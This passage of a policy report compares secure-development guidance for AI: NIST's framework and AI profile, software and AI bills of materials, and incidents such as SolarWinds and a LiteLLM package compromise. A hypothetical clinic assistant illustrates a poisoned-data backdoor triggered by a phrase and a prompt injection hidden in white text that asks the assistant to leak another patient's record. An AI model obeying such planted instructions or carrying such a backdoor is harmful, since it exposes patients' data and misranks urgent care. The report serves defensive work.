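# Should secure-development guidance for AI systems apply to the product, the supply chain or both?

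## Three things guidance can govern: process, supply chain and product

Secure-development guidance consists of recommendations, standards and laws on how to build software that attackers cannot easily break into, alter or turn against its users. Governments and standards bodies wrote most of it for ordinary software and have recently extended it to artificial intelligence. Its publishers include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Union, the UK government and ETSI, a European standards body, and their guidance does not all cover the same things. Guidance can govern how a developer works, the components the developer gets from others, or the finished product that a customer buys, and applying one kind can miss faults that applying another would catch.

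An AI model is the trained component, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. An AI system is the software or service that contains the model, along with screens, databases and connections to other software. The product is what a firm sells or releases, either a model alone or a whole system. A deployed system is a product that a particular user has installed and is running, with that user's settings and data.

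### Three claims

The scopes are easiest to tell apart by what a firm can claim after following the guidance.

Guidance on the development process helps a firm support the claim "we worked this way". The process covers designing, training, testing and releasing a model or system, including the people, tools and computers involved. A firm making this claim can show who had access to the machines that assemble its software, or that a second person reviewed each change. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of secure development practices, is guidance of this kind. In a draft revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) expect such practices to leave fewer vulnerabilities in a release, limit the damage from those that remain and remove the causes so that the same mistakes do not recur. Following the practices therefore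 makes a secure release more likely, but it does not establish that a particular release will withstand a particular attack.

Guidance on the supply chain supports the claim that a system's parts came from the stated sources, unaltered. The AI supply chain consists of the outside organisations and components (data, models, software libraries, hosting) from which a developer builds an AI system. A component's provenance is the record of where it came from and what others did to it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares tracking provenance to food manufacturing. A food maker records the supplier and batch number of every ingredient, and when a batch turns out to be contaminated, the supplier can warn every other maker who received it. Each supplier needs the same records for its own inputs. Provenance doesn't establish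 whether a component is any good, since an ingredient can be accurately labelled and still be contaminated.

Guidance on the product supports the claim that the product resists specific attacks. Under the Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for testing such claims, an evaluation covers a "target of evaluation" with fixed boundaries, a configuration and an operating environment, and is based on a written account of the threats and assumptions. The resulting claim does not cover attacks missing from that account, and it may not cover a customer who sets the product up differently.

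US policy now distinguishes two of these scopes. President Trump's Executive Order 14306 of 2025, which prompted the SSDF revision, mentions the secure development and delivery of software and, as a separate item, "the security of the software itself".

### Where the scopes overlap

The same AI model can be one organisation's product and part of another's supply chain. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's adaptation of the SSDF to AI, gives the example of a model that one organisation produces, a second runs inside a system it hosts, and others use. The weights are the producer's product, but the host receives them as a component and does not see the training run behind them. The host could get different kinds of assurance about the weights by asking the producer for a statement of how it worked,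 asking for a record of the file's origin, or testing the weights itself.

Sheh and Geappen divide the AI supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, each with roles such as user, host and creator. A firm may hold several of these roles and share some with other firms. Some participants do not know they are part of the chain. For example, a website's owner may never learn that somebody else's training set includes pictures stored on the site. A developer can hardly ask that owner for evidence of secure working practices.

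Definitions also differ on where the supply chain ends. Sheh and Geappen note that much of the literature limits it to the software, the training data and the model. They also include material that the system draws on while it is running. If a user asks for a poem in the style of some attached poems, they count the attached poems as part of the supply chain, but not the request. Under the narrower definition, the poems are input, and handling hostile input is part of securing the product.

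### What AI adds to ordinary software

In an ordinary program, programmers write the rules and a reviewer can read them. A model also gets its behaviour from data. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues at NIST say that the traditional boundary between a system's code and its data is blurring, and that people operating these systems in plain human language complicates this further. A request and the document it concerns can reach the model as the same kind of text. They also warn that developers may acquire training data from unknown and untrusted sources. A training set therefore needs the protection that firms used to reserve for source code, although it may be too large for anyone to read.

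A developer can keep a version history of the code that defines a model's architecture and rebuild the program from it. The final weights, however, come out of training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on narrower data), and Booth and colleagues write that there are limits to how fully developers can track what went into them. They advise developers to apply secure practices as far as possible and document what those practices don't cover. Inspecting the finished weights may not provide the missing information, because some models are so complex that they are hard to examine thoroughly. A customer can confirm that a file of weights is exactly the one its maker released without either of them knowing everything the model will do.

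A vendor can also retrain a model after selling it. Ordinary software changes after sale too, but an engineer can compare the new code with the old line by line. A retrained model may behave differently even though no code has changed, so a security test applies only to the version tested. The customer may not notice the change. Sheh and Geappen imagine a tablet running medical recording software, where a routine update adds an AI-based predictive keyboard. The person filling in patient records, used to the old keyboard, may not realise at first that anything is different.

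### From product evaluation to supplier practice

Governments started with the product. According to Common Criteria's *CC Documentation*, the United States issued its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in 1983 and made them a standard in 1985. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015), named after the criteria's nickname, traces how US strategy shifted from funding research and system development to evaluating commercial products. Canada and several European countries wrote their own criteria. In June 1993 the sponsors of the separate schemes began the Common Criteria project to align them. They completed version 1.0 in January 1996 and version 2.0 in the spring of 1998, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted the result as ISO 15408 in 1999.

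The standard has kept its focus on the product. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), since superseded by a newer edition, has the stated purpose of evaluating "security properties of IT products". Evaluators look at how the developer works as evidence about the product. The 2022 edition also has a chapter on composition, which covers products assembled from parts already evaluated. Well before anyone applied the idea to AI models, people knew that product and supply chain overlap.

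Booth and colleagues observe in the SSDF draft that few standard models for running a software project cover security in detail. Specialists therefore wrote separate guidance on secure development processes. The SSDF collects high-level practices from that guidance and adds none of its own.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion, which many organisations, including US federal agencies, used to monitor their networks. The fullest public chronology of the attack on it is in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019, by its chief executive's account; the US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Starting in February 2020, they planted malicious code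 in a file that SolarWinds then shipped in Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. The code stayed inactive on a customer's machine for about two weeks, then gathered information about the system and in some cases contacted the intruders' servers. The intruders chose which victims to pursue. A security firm found the first evidence in November 2020. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the intruders broke into fewer than 100. A National Security Council official put the number of federal agencies affected at nine.

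Policy changed because of how the intruders inserted their code. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that they never modified the company's source code repository. They inserted their code during the automated build, the step that turns source code into the program that customers install, and they had rehearsed this in October 2019. A review of the stored source would therefore have missed the inserted code, as would a check of the update's origin, because the update did come from SolarWinds.

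Checking the repaired product did not rule out all risk either. On 13 December 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive, *ED 21-01*, which ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion. In January 2021, CISA added that the National Security Agency had examined an updated version and verified that the malicious code was gone. But CISA warned that running this version might still carry some risk, because the intruders had enjoyed "longstanding, covert access to the build process" and were probably well placed to find weaknesses in Orion that nobody else knew about.

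GAO classes the incident as a software supply chain attack, which it was for SolarWinds' customers, but within SolarWinds it was a failure of the development process. As part of its remedy, the company changed that process and now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate user credentials, and compares the results. A model developer would struggle to do the same for a model's weights, because a large training run is expensive to repeat and two runs seldom produce identical weights.

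President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, prompted in part, according to GAO, by the SolarWinds compromise. The full text appeared five days later in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021). In its fourth section Biden directed NIST to produce guidance that would include:

- separate build environments and strong authentication for the people who use them;
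- up-to-date provenance data for code and components;
- a software bill of materials, that is, a list of a program's components, for each product;
- attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it follows secure practices.

The order also covered the product. It required NIST to provide criteria for evaluating both software and the practices of its developers and suppliers, and to recommend minimum standards for vendors' testing of their source code. Most of the list, though, concerns how suppliers build software and what they build it from. The order backed the guidance with the government's purchasing power by requiring the Office of Management and Budget to take steps to make agencies comply with it for software they procured from then on. In 2023 Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the approach to AI by instructing NIST to write the companion to the SSDF that Booth, Souppaya and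 colleagues published the following year.

### A clinic, its vendor and four faults

Suppose a clinic buys a triage assistant, a program that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The vendor started with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, from a public hub where developers share models. It fine-tuned the model on medical correspondence and connected it to the clinic's patient records, so that the assistant can look up a patient's history before ranking a message.

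NIST calls whoever builds a model or system a "producer" and whoever obtains one an "acquirer". The developer of the base model is a producer, and the clinic is an acquirer. The vendor is both, because it obtained one model, made another from it and built a system around the result. The hub only stores and passes on the file.

The assistant might still give a flawless demonstration and sort ordinary messages correctly with any of four faults. One is in the vendor's build machine, and SolarWinds suffered the equivalent. The other three correspond to risks that Booth and colleagues list for AI: training data from untrusted sources, tampering with weights, and input written to carry an attack.

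1. An intruder has taken over the vendor's build machine, the computer that packages the assistant for release, and adds code to every version that leaves it. The vendor's own source code is clean.

2. Someone swaps the model file between the hub and the vendor. The base developer published a sound model. The vendor fine-tuned a different one in the belief that it was the same.

3. The base developer trained on poisoned data. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Here the planted material has left a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger occurs in the input: a certain phrase in a message, say, makes the assistant rank it as routine. The file that the vendor downloaded is exactly the file that the developer released.

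4. A patient uploads a letter with hidden instructions in it, perhaps in white type on a white page, to copy another patient's record into the reply. If the assistant obeys, that is prompt injection. Nobody has tampered with the code, the model file or the training data, and the letter arrives months after the sale.

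## Guidance for the development process: the NIST framework and its AI profile

Guidance on the development process applies most directly to fault 1, the intruder on the vendor's build machine. NIST's SSDF is the main such guidance in the United States. NIST published version 1.0 as a white paper in April 2020, version 1.1 in February 2022 and the AI profile in July 2024. Both documents are voluntary for private firms, though federal agencies have asked software suppliers to attest that they follow some of the practices.

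### Groups, practices and tasks

NIST sorts the SSDF's practices into four groups, each with a two-letter code:

- Prepare the Organization (PO): set security requirements, assign roles, train staff, choose tools and protect the machines on which people develop software.
- Protect the Software (PS): keep unauthorised people from reading or changing code, give customers a way to check that a release is genuine, and archive each release.
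- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW): design against likely attacks, reuse sound components, write and review code carefully, test the result and ship it with safe default settings.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV): look for flaws that remain after release, fix them according to risk and trace them to their causes.

Each practice in the SSDF consists of one or more tasks, which come with optional examples and references to related standards. Practice PO.5, for instance, covers the security of development environments and has two tasks. In PO.5.1, a developer separates the environments from one another and protects each of them, using measures such as multi-factor authentication, network barriers that stop an intruder from moving between environments, and minimal direct human access to build services. In PO.5.2, the developer hardens the individual machines that its designers, programmers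 and testers use.

Version 1.0 of the NIST framework did not include practice PO.5. NIST added it in a September 2021 draft, four months after Executive Order 14028 called for separate build environments. The draft also added a task on sharing provenance data.

In NIST's draft of SSDF version 1.2, Booth and colleagues describe outcomes and let each firm choose its techniques. They do not define terms such as "qualified person" or "well-secured", so each firm has to decide what these mean. They also expect firms to weigh risk, cost and feasibility before choosing practices, and they reject the idea of a checklist. This flexibility lets firms of any size use the framework, but two firms can both claim to follow it and still protect their software very differently. Booth and colleagues do not estimate how many vulnerabilities the practices prevent.

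### Who and what the AI profile covers

NIST's project web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, defines a community profile as a baseline of SSDF practices and tasks with additions for a particular use. The AI profile by Booth and colleagues keeps the SSDF's structure, changes some of its wording and adds AI-specific advice for most of the tasks. A firm needs both documents because the profile does not repeat the SSDF's examples.

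The profile has three audiences. AI model producers develop their own generative AI models or dual-use foundation models. AI system producers build software that uses such a model. AI system acquirers obtain a product or service that contains one or more AI systems. The profile's glossary defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do serious harm to security or public health. Someone developing a small program that predicts missed appointments from a spreadsheet would fall outside these audiences, although much of the advice would suit them too.

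Booth and colleagues limit the scope to AI model development, which includes finding data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software. They exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems, and all data governance except the cybersecurity of data that developers use to make a model. For the clinic's triage assistant, the scope covers the vendor's choice of medical correspondence, its fine-tuning run, its tests and its work on the connection to patient records, but not the clinic's own settings, user accounts or daily monitoring.

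The profile makes no distinction between human-written and AI-generated code, on the assumption that developers should check all of it before use. CIS, a security non-profit, and SAFECode, an industry forum, take the same view in their guide to assessing firms' practices, which builds on the SSDF (CIS and SAFECode, 2026).

### Priorities and labels

The profile contains 48 tasks, each with a suggested priority. High-priority tasks are critically important to the security of AI model development compared with the others, medium-priority tasks support that security directly, and low-priority tasks are beneficial but generally no more important than most. Booth and colleagues rate 21 tasks high, 22 medium and five low, and expect firms to adjust the ratings.

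Each piece of advice beside a task has one of three labels: R for a recommendation, which a firm should follow; C for a consideration, which it should think about following; or N for a note, which only gives information. The label follows the task's number, so PO.1.2.R1 is the first recommendation under task PO.1.2.

The difference between a recommendation (R) and a consideration (C) can matter a great deal to a customer. Under PS.3.2, Booth and colleagues recommend that a developer track the provenance of a model and its components, but they list disclosing the origin of the training data only as a consideration. A developer can therefore follow every recommendation under that task and tell its customers nothing about its data. Similarly, developers should allow only indirect access to model weights, and should consider preventing all human access to them.

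### What the profile adds for AI

Six of the 48 tasks are new, in the sense that version 1.1 of the SSDF has no equivalent.

| Task | Priority | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Continuously monitors how software behaves in the development environments, to detect suspicious activity |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protects training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and change |
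| PS.1.3 | High | Protects model weights and configuration parameters in the same way |
| PW.3.1 | High | Analyses data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Tracks where data came from, and records which data have no known origin |
| PW.3.3 | Medium | Puts adversarial samples, inputs that someone has designed to mislead a model, into training and testing data |

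PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 extend the SSDF's protection of code to data and weights. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the weights apart from the training data and monitoring both for changes. They also suggest further measures in proportion to the risk, such as encrypting the weights, requiring several people to approve access, or storing the weights on machines with no network connection. A developer might also record a cryptographic hash, a short value, computed from a file, that changes if the file does. An open-weight model's weights don't need to be secret, but an intruder could still replace them before release, so their integrity matters just as much.

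The three PW.3 tasks address material that comes from elsewhere. Securing a dataset does not protect against text that someone planted in it before the developer collected it. PW.3.1 therefore calls for examining the content, suggesting methods such as looking for anomalies, filtering, fact-checking and having a person explore the data. Booth and colleagues do not say how much poisoned material these methods would find. They concede that a developer cannot always establish where data came from, and in such cases PW.3.2 calls only for a record that the origin is unknown.

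Some smaller changes tighten existing tasks. When a firm reviews a software design, the SSDF lets it use a qualified outsider, an automated check or both, while the profile calls for both. The profile also calls for developers to retest a model whenever they retrain it or add new sources of data.

### Beyond the model's development

Several tasks extend beyond the developer's own work to the supply chain. Under PS.3.2, a developer collects and shares provenance data for every component of a release, for example in a software bill of materials. Under PW.4.4, a high-priority task, the developer verifies the integrity, provenance and security of any model or other AI component it acquires, including datasets and the reward models that score outputs during training. It should also scan and thoroughly test these components before use. The clinic's vendor would have to apply PW.4.4 to the open-weight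 model it downloaded.

How developers and suppliers divide the security work depends on how the developer obtains the component. Under PO.1.3, the developer communicates its security requirements to third parties that supply commercial components. When it downloads a free component from a public hub, there is no such supplier, so the developer can only check what it receives.

Other tasks extend to operation, which the scope statement excludes. Task RV.1.1 is to gather information about possible vulnerabilities from customers, users and public sources. Booth and colleagues add to this task a recommendation to log, monitor and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs. Once the assistant is in use at the clinic, its inputs are patients' messages, and somebody has to collect and read the logs there. The recommendation refers to PO.5.3, which covers only development environments, so a firm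 could take it to mean logging only during development. But that reading fits poorly with the rest of RV.1.1, which is about how people who already have the model can report problems with it.

Under a similar recommendation, PW.5.1, developers should write code that logs and validates inputs and outputs and cleans or drops suspicious ones. This is easier to reconcile with the stated scope because developers write the code before release, even though it runs afterwards. Under RV.2.2, by contrast, a firm sets criteria for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version, and considers how to carry on without it. At the clinic, staff might sort messages by hand. Only someone who runs the system can put such a plan into effect.

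### Dividing the work and recording the gaps

Booth and colleagues expect that several organisations may share responsibility for the practices. They suggest that an acquirer make an agreement with the system producer, the model producer or both. The agreement would specify who is responsible for each practice and task, and how each party will attest that it has done its part. For instance, the clinic's agreement with its vendor could make the vendor responsible for PO.5.1 and the clinic responsible for keeping the logs under RV.1.1.

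The AI profile's wording is weaker than that of the draft of version 1.2. Under the profile an acquirer *can* make such an agreement, whereas under the draft a customer who runs software on somebody else's platform *should* make one. Neither document provides a default division for parties without an agreement.

Even a willing model producer can't account for everything that shaped the weights, so Booth and colleagues want firms to document what their practices don't cover. A customer can ask for that document, which may be more informative than a general statement that the firm follows the profile.

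The gap also affects repairs. In the RV group, NIST assumes that a developer can find the cause of a flaw and remove it. For a model, the cause may lie in the training data, and Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the data afterwards can help to find it. Yet they ask developers only to consider storing the data, and they give low priority to archiving a release's supporting records, including documentation of the training process. A developer that finds the cause may have to retrain the model, and Booth and colleagues advise taking that time and expense into account when choosing a response.

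### Why NIST stopped at deployment

NIST published a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. On the last day, OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking, sent a letter asking for a wider scope. It argued that a model brings risks to the software and organisations around it that extend beyond the model's development. It wanted NIST to stress continuous monitoring of running AI systems, with real-time alerts, and to have firms verify and monitor every component used to deploy a language model. In its view, people working with older methods detect and respond to attacks too slowly.

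OpenPolicy has an interest in this outcome, because its letter names several AI security companies among those it works with, and more monitoring would bring such firms more customers. But the argument doesn't depend on that interest, and the profile gives the argument some support. Booth and colleagues list malicious user queries among the new risks of AI and set out to identify practices to address those risks. Part of the defence against such queries has to happen while the system is running.

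NIST revised the draft slightly but did not change its scope. The draft of PO.5.1, as OpenPolicy quotes it, has two pieces of AI-specific advice. The final version has seven, and the additions include continuous monitoring of training pipelines. The draft advised limiting how heavily users may draw on a model. In the final version, Booth and colleagues added "during model development", which confines this advice to the period before release. OpenPolicy had also proposed rewording practices PO.1 to PO.4, mostly to call for continuous updating or more automation, but Booth and colleagues did not adopt those changes.

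The profile excludes deployment and operation, it states, to be consistent with version 1.1 of the SSDF and with Executive Order 14110, which had called for "secure development practices". That reason concerns NIST's instructions and doesn't establish whether the limit is good for security. A more practical reason appears in a footnote to the draft of version 1.2, where Booth and colleagues observe that different parties typically carry out the SSDF and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which helps organisations manage security in their operations. For example, a clinic cannot secure a training run, nor can a base developer configure the clinic's accounts. Separate guidance for each therefore makes sense, provided that the clinic also receives guidance suited to AI.

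### Executive Order 14306 and the draft of version 1.2

Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 called for a revised SSDF with "practices, procedures, controls, and implementation examples" for developing and delivering software securely and reliably, "as well as the security of the software itself". Taken literally, the last phrase means that the guidance should cover the product. NIST released its draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025.

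The draft has two new practices. One of them, PO.6, is to keep improving the firm's own security procedures. Its three tasks, which all concern the development process, are to update development environments as new threats appear, to adopt tools and techniques that prevent errors, and to improve the handling of vulnerabilities. For the second task, a firm might move to a programming language that rules out a whole class of mistakes.

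PS.4 covers updates, so it is closer to the product that customers use. Developers should test each release thoroughly, roll it out in stages, let customers return to the previous version and keep the delivery system reliable. Booth and colleagues would prefer customers to control when updates take effect. The clinic could then try a retrained version of the assistant on old messages before letting it sort new ones. But the draft does not mention retrained models, and PS.4 does not specify which changes in a model's behaviour developers should look for.

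The other response to the order's last phrase consists mainly of new examples. Developers could prohibit default passwords, run as little of a program as possible with special privileges, check third-party libraries for changes of ownership, or use mathematical proof to confirm that critical code is correct. One revised task, RV.1.2, now covers a program's default and other common configurations as well as its code. Several of these measures would make the finished software more secure, but the examples are optional, so a firm can follow version 1.2 without adopting any of them. Booth and colleagues asked reviewers whether the order's phrase called for further changes, so they may not have considered the matter settled.

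One new example is that developers could choose a well-structured input format that is easy to validate, such as a form with a date-of-birth field. This example fits AI systems poorly. The triage assistant is meant to read free text from patients, and no such format can separate instructions to the assistant from descriptions of symptoms.

NIST planned to publish the final version 1.2 by 31 March 2026, but its project page, updated on 13 April 2026, still listed version 1.1 as the final version.

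NIST also planned a project on putting the framework into practice through "DevSecOps", which means building security checks into the automated steps that take code from a programmer to a running service. The agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence finalized the plan in November 2022, according to the news list in NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*.

### The AI profile after the revocation of Executive Order 14110

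President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile and still listed it as "Final" in March 2026. In a January 2025 copy of the project page, NIST (2025) described the profile as supporting the order, which the page no longer mentions. The profile also has a separate legal basis, because NIST developed it under its responsibilities in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014.

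The revocation removed half of the stated reason for the scope. The other half, consistency with version 1.1 of the SSDF, will weaken if NIST finalises version 1.2. The draft of version 1.2 contains no practice specific to AI and does not adopt the six tasks from the profile. A firm that wanted to use both documents would find no counterpart in the profile to the draft's PO.6 or PS.4. It would also find two meanings for PW.3, which covers checking training data in the profile but in the draft marks an old practice on third-party software that NIST has since moved to PW.4. A contract that cites "PW.3" would therefore need to name the document as well.

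### The intruder on the build machine

The SSDF offers several layers of defence against fault 1. If the vendor follows PO.5.1 closely, the build machine is separate from the office network, and the few people who can log in must use multi-factor authentication. If an intruder gets in anyway, the monitoring in PO.5.3 may raise an alarm, for instance when an unfamiliar process starts during a build.

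The vendor could also compare builds, as SolarWinds now does. One example in the draft of version 1.2 is setting up reproducible builds, which turn the same source code into an identical program every time. The vendor can then build the assistant on a second machine and look for differences. The added code would show up unless the intruder controlled both machines.

This comparison works for the assistant's code but not for its fine-tuned weights, which a second training run would seldom reproduce. For the weights, the vendor can use PS.1.3, recording a hash when fine-tuning ends and checking that the file in the packaged release still matches. An intruder who had also reached the training machine could have altered the weights before the vendor recorded the hash. The profile therefore adds training environments to those a developer should separate and protect under PO.5.

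The SolarWinds case suggests that other practices would miss code added during the build. Source review under PW.7 would find nothing wrong, and a digital signature under PS.2.1 may even make the bad release look trustworthy, because the vendor signs whatever the build machine produces. Tests of the finished program could reveal the code only if it acts during the test. Staged updates under PS.4 would limit the number of customers affected only if somebody noticed the problem before the next stage.

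The AI profile's priorities don't entirely suit this fault. Booth and colleagues rate PO.5.1 and PO.5.3 high, but they give low priority to both tasks on configuring build tools, PW.6.1 and PW.6.2. In the SSDF draft, the examples for those tasks include checking that the tools are genuine and performing all builds in a dedicated, tightly controlled environment. Archiving releases under PS.3.1, also a low priority, would let the vendor work out afterwards which versions contained the intruder's code. A vendor that started with the high-priority tasks and ran out of money could reasonably leave all three tasks until later.

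## Guidance for the supply chain: recording and checking components

A vendor with well-protected build machines can still make a bad product out of a bad component, such as the swapped model file in fault 2. Under supply-chain guidance, a developer should identify the suppliers and components it depends on, record the components, check each one on arrival and keep watching for problems discovered later.

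NIST's general guide to the subject is SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*, which it revised in 2022. NIST wrote it mainly for organisations that acquire technology, and advises them to manage supplier risks at every level, from senior managers' strategy down to the assessment of a single product. The guide is not specific to AI, but the clinic's vendor could use it to decide which suppliers to examine most closely, and then follow task PW.4.4 in the AI profile of the SSDF when it examines a model.

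### Finding the suppliers

The vendor can name its two most obvious suppliers, the base developer and the hub, without guidance. Sheh and Geappen offer their list of roles to help find the others and work out whom to ask about each risk. For data, they distinguish creators, who produce it; aggregators, who define a collection; hosts, who store it; and users, who train on it. An aggregator may not store any of the data. Its collection could be a list of links to pictures on other people's websites, and some of the pictures may change before a developer downloads them. A developer that records only the collection's name will not know afterwards which pictures it received.

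Another reason software libraries are hard to trace is that each may depend on further libraries that the developer never chose. In December 2021 programmers learned of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging library. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026), in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*, report that more than 10 million software projects contained the library as a hidden dependency. A firm had to find out whether it was using the library before it could repair anything.

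### The software bill of materials

A firm with a software bill of materials (SBOM) can answer that question by searching a list. The current international reference is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published on 29 July with 17 partners from the United States and other countries. It replaces a 2021 list from another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Some national agencies have also written more detailed guidance, including Germany's technical requirements and India's guidelines on several kinds of bill of materials.

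CISA and its partners set out 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, date, the tool used to create it and its digital signature. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, relationship to other components, hash, and the method used to compute the hash. Ten of the 17 fields are new since 2021, including both hash fields. An SBOM that met only the old minimum could therefore list a component without giving the customer any way to check that the file matched.

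The partners also say that an SBOM should list every component, including indirect ones, in a machine-readable format, and that each new release should have a new SBOM. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. This guidance is not legally binding, but EU law will require many manufacturers to draw up an SBOM.

The fields also apply to AI software, but they don't suit model weights well. The rules allow an SBOM to leave out files that are not code, and CISA defines the hash as one computed from an "executable component artifact". A file of weights is mostly numbers, so a vendor could read these rules as permission to omit it. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may have components that its minimum fields don't capture, and refers readers to separate work by the G7.

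### What an AI bill of materials adds

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists models and datasets as well as software components. The two main file formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for them. According to Zhang and colleagues, CycloneDX added its fields in June 2023, and SPDX added similar ones in version 3.0. Developers still have to agree on which fields to fill in.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed an answer on 12 May in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The group developed it from a June 2025 concept paper hosted by the German agency BSI, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025). The 2026 document lists 50 elements in seven clusters. One cluster describes the record itself, and the others cover the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures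 and its performance. The elements are voluntary, and the group intends them as additions to an ordinary SBOM.

A shortened entry for the clinic's assistant might look like this, with invented details:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Triage model, 2.1 |
| Model producer | The vendor (fine-tuning); the base developer (original training) |
| Model description | Ranks patients' messages by urgency; unreliable in languages other than English |
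| Model hash value | 9f2c… (SHA-256), for the fine-tuned weights |
| Derived from | Base model, 3.0; hash 4b71… (SHA-256) |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Letters from three clinics, under contract; contains medical records; hash c08e… |
| Base training dataset | Provenance unknown; hash unknown |
| Security controls | Filters on input and output |

The row "Derived from" matters most for fault 2. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lets an author record that one component is largely derived from another. The corresponding field in CISA's list covers only a component that another one needs to operate. The assistant runs on the fine-tuned weights and no longer needs the base model's file, so an author following CISA's definition alone could leave the base model out of the record. CISA also wants a single producer for each component, whereas the G7 group allows several, such as firms that shared the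 training and fine-tuning of a model.

Vendors will often be unable to complete the training-data part of the record. The G7 group asks for a dataset's sources, how people collected, processed and labelled it, and its hash. The clinic's vendor can supply all of this for its own letters but perhaps none of it for the base model. The vendor would then honestly write "unknown", but the clinic could not tell whether the base model's developer had lost track of its data or had refused to describe it.

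For information about a model's training, the G7 group accepts a link to existing documentation, such as a model card. In a model card, the developer describes the model's performance and intended uses. Sheh and Geappen liken it to a nutrition label rather than a list of ingredients, although some cards also describe the training data.

### How much to record

Government buyers discussed these questions on 9 July 2025, ten months before the G7 list appeared. Three researchers from the Secure Software Supply Chain Center, a US academic project, held a day of talks with 12 people from six US agencies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming the participants or their agencies.

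Participants held that systems based on large language models are still software. Security specialists can record vulnerabilities in them in the public catalogues used for other software, and anyone who analyses them only as AI will miss most of the problem. This supports starting from an ordinary SBOM, as CISA and the G7 group both advise. The triage assistant contains a lot of conventional code besides its one model file, and an intruder may find the libraries easier to attack than the weights.

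The participants were less certain about what to add for AI. They observed that everybody was doing it differently, and that some records covered the model and its data but ignored how the system operates. They also doubted that everything should go into the new formats. Hamer and colleagues report that participants "were not sure what the bare minimum fields should be", so they were uncertain rather than divided. The G7 group has since provided a common list, though its 50 elements are more than a bare minimum. The group left out one candidate, a system's degree of autonomy, partly because different countries may deal with that through other rules.

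### What hashes, signatures and provenance prove

A bill of materials lists only what the vendor should have received, so the vendor has to examine the file to find out what arrived.

SHA-256, a common method of computing a file's hash, produces a 64-character value that changes completely if a single weight in the model changes. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value, so if the vendor's value matches the one the base developer published, the two files are identical. The vendor can't tell from the match who published the value, so it has to get the value from a source it trusts.

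A digital signature links the file to whoever signed it. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. A large model may consist of many files, so in the model-signing method from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, a tool hashes each file and the developer signs the resulting list. The signature shows who released the model and that nobody has changed it since. A signed model can still be harmful, because the developer may have signed a model with a backdoor, and a thief who steals the secret key can sign anything.

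Build provenance is a record of how a file was made, covering the source code and other inputs, the process and the output. The service that built the file usually signs the record. The best-known framework for build provenance is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google introduced in 2021 and OpenSSF now runs. Of its four levels, level 0 has no provenance, level 1 requires a record, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 adds protections against tampering with the build or forging the record. Customers can use the record to reject a program that did not come from the producer's official source code and build service. But if an intruder has taken over the official build, the program may be malicious even if the record is accurate.

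The same limit applies to the software bill of materials (SBOM). A signature lets the customer check that the SBOM has not been changed since its author signed it, but CISA treats the SBOM's accuracy and completeness as separate questions. The customer might investigate these by analysing the program for components that the SBOM omits.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Developers use the LiteLLM package to send requests to many companies' AI models. They usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. On 24 March 2026, intruders published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March and links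 it to attacks on several other projects.

The intruders used stolen credentials to upload malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's official build. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so a review of it would have found nothing. The malicious versions searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's.

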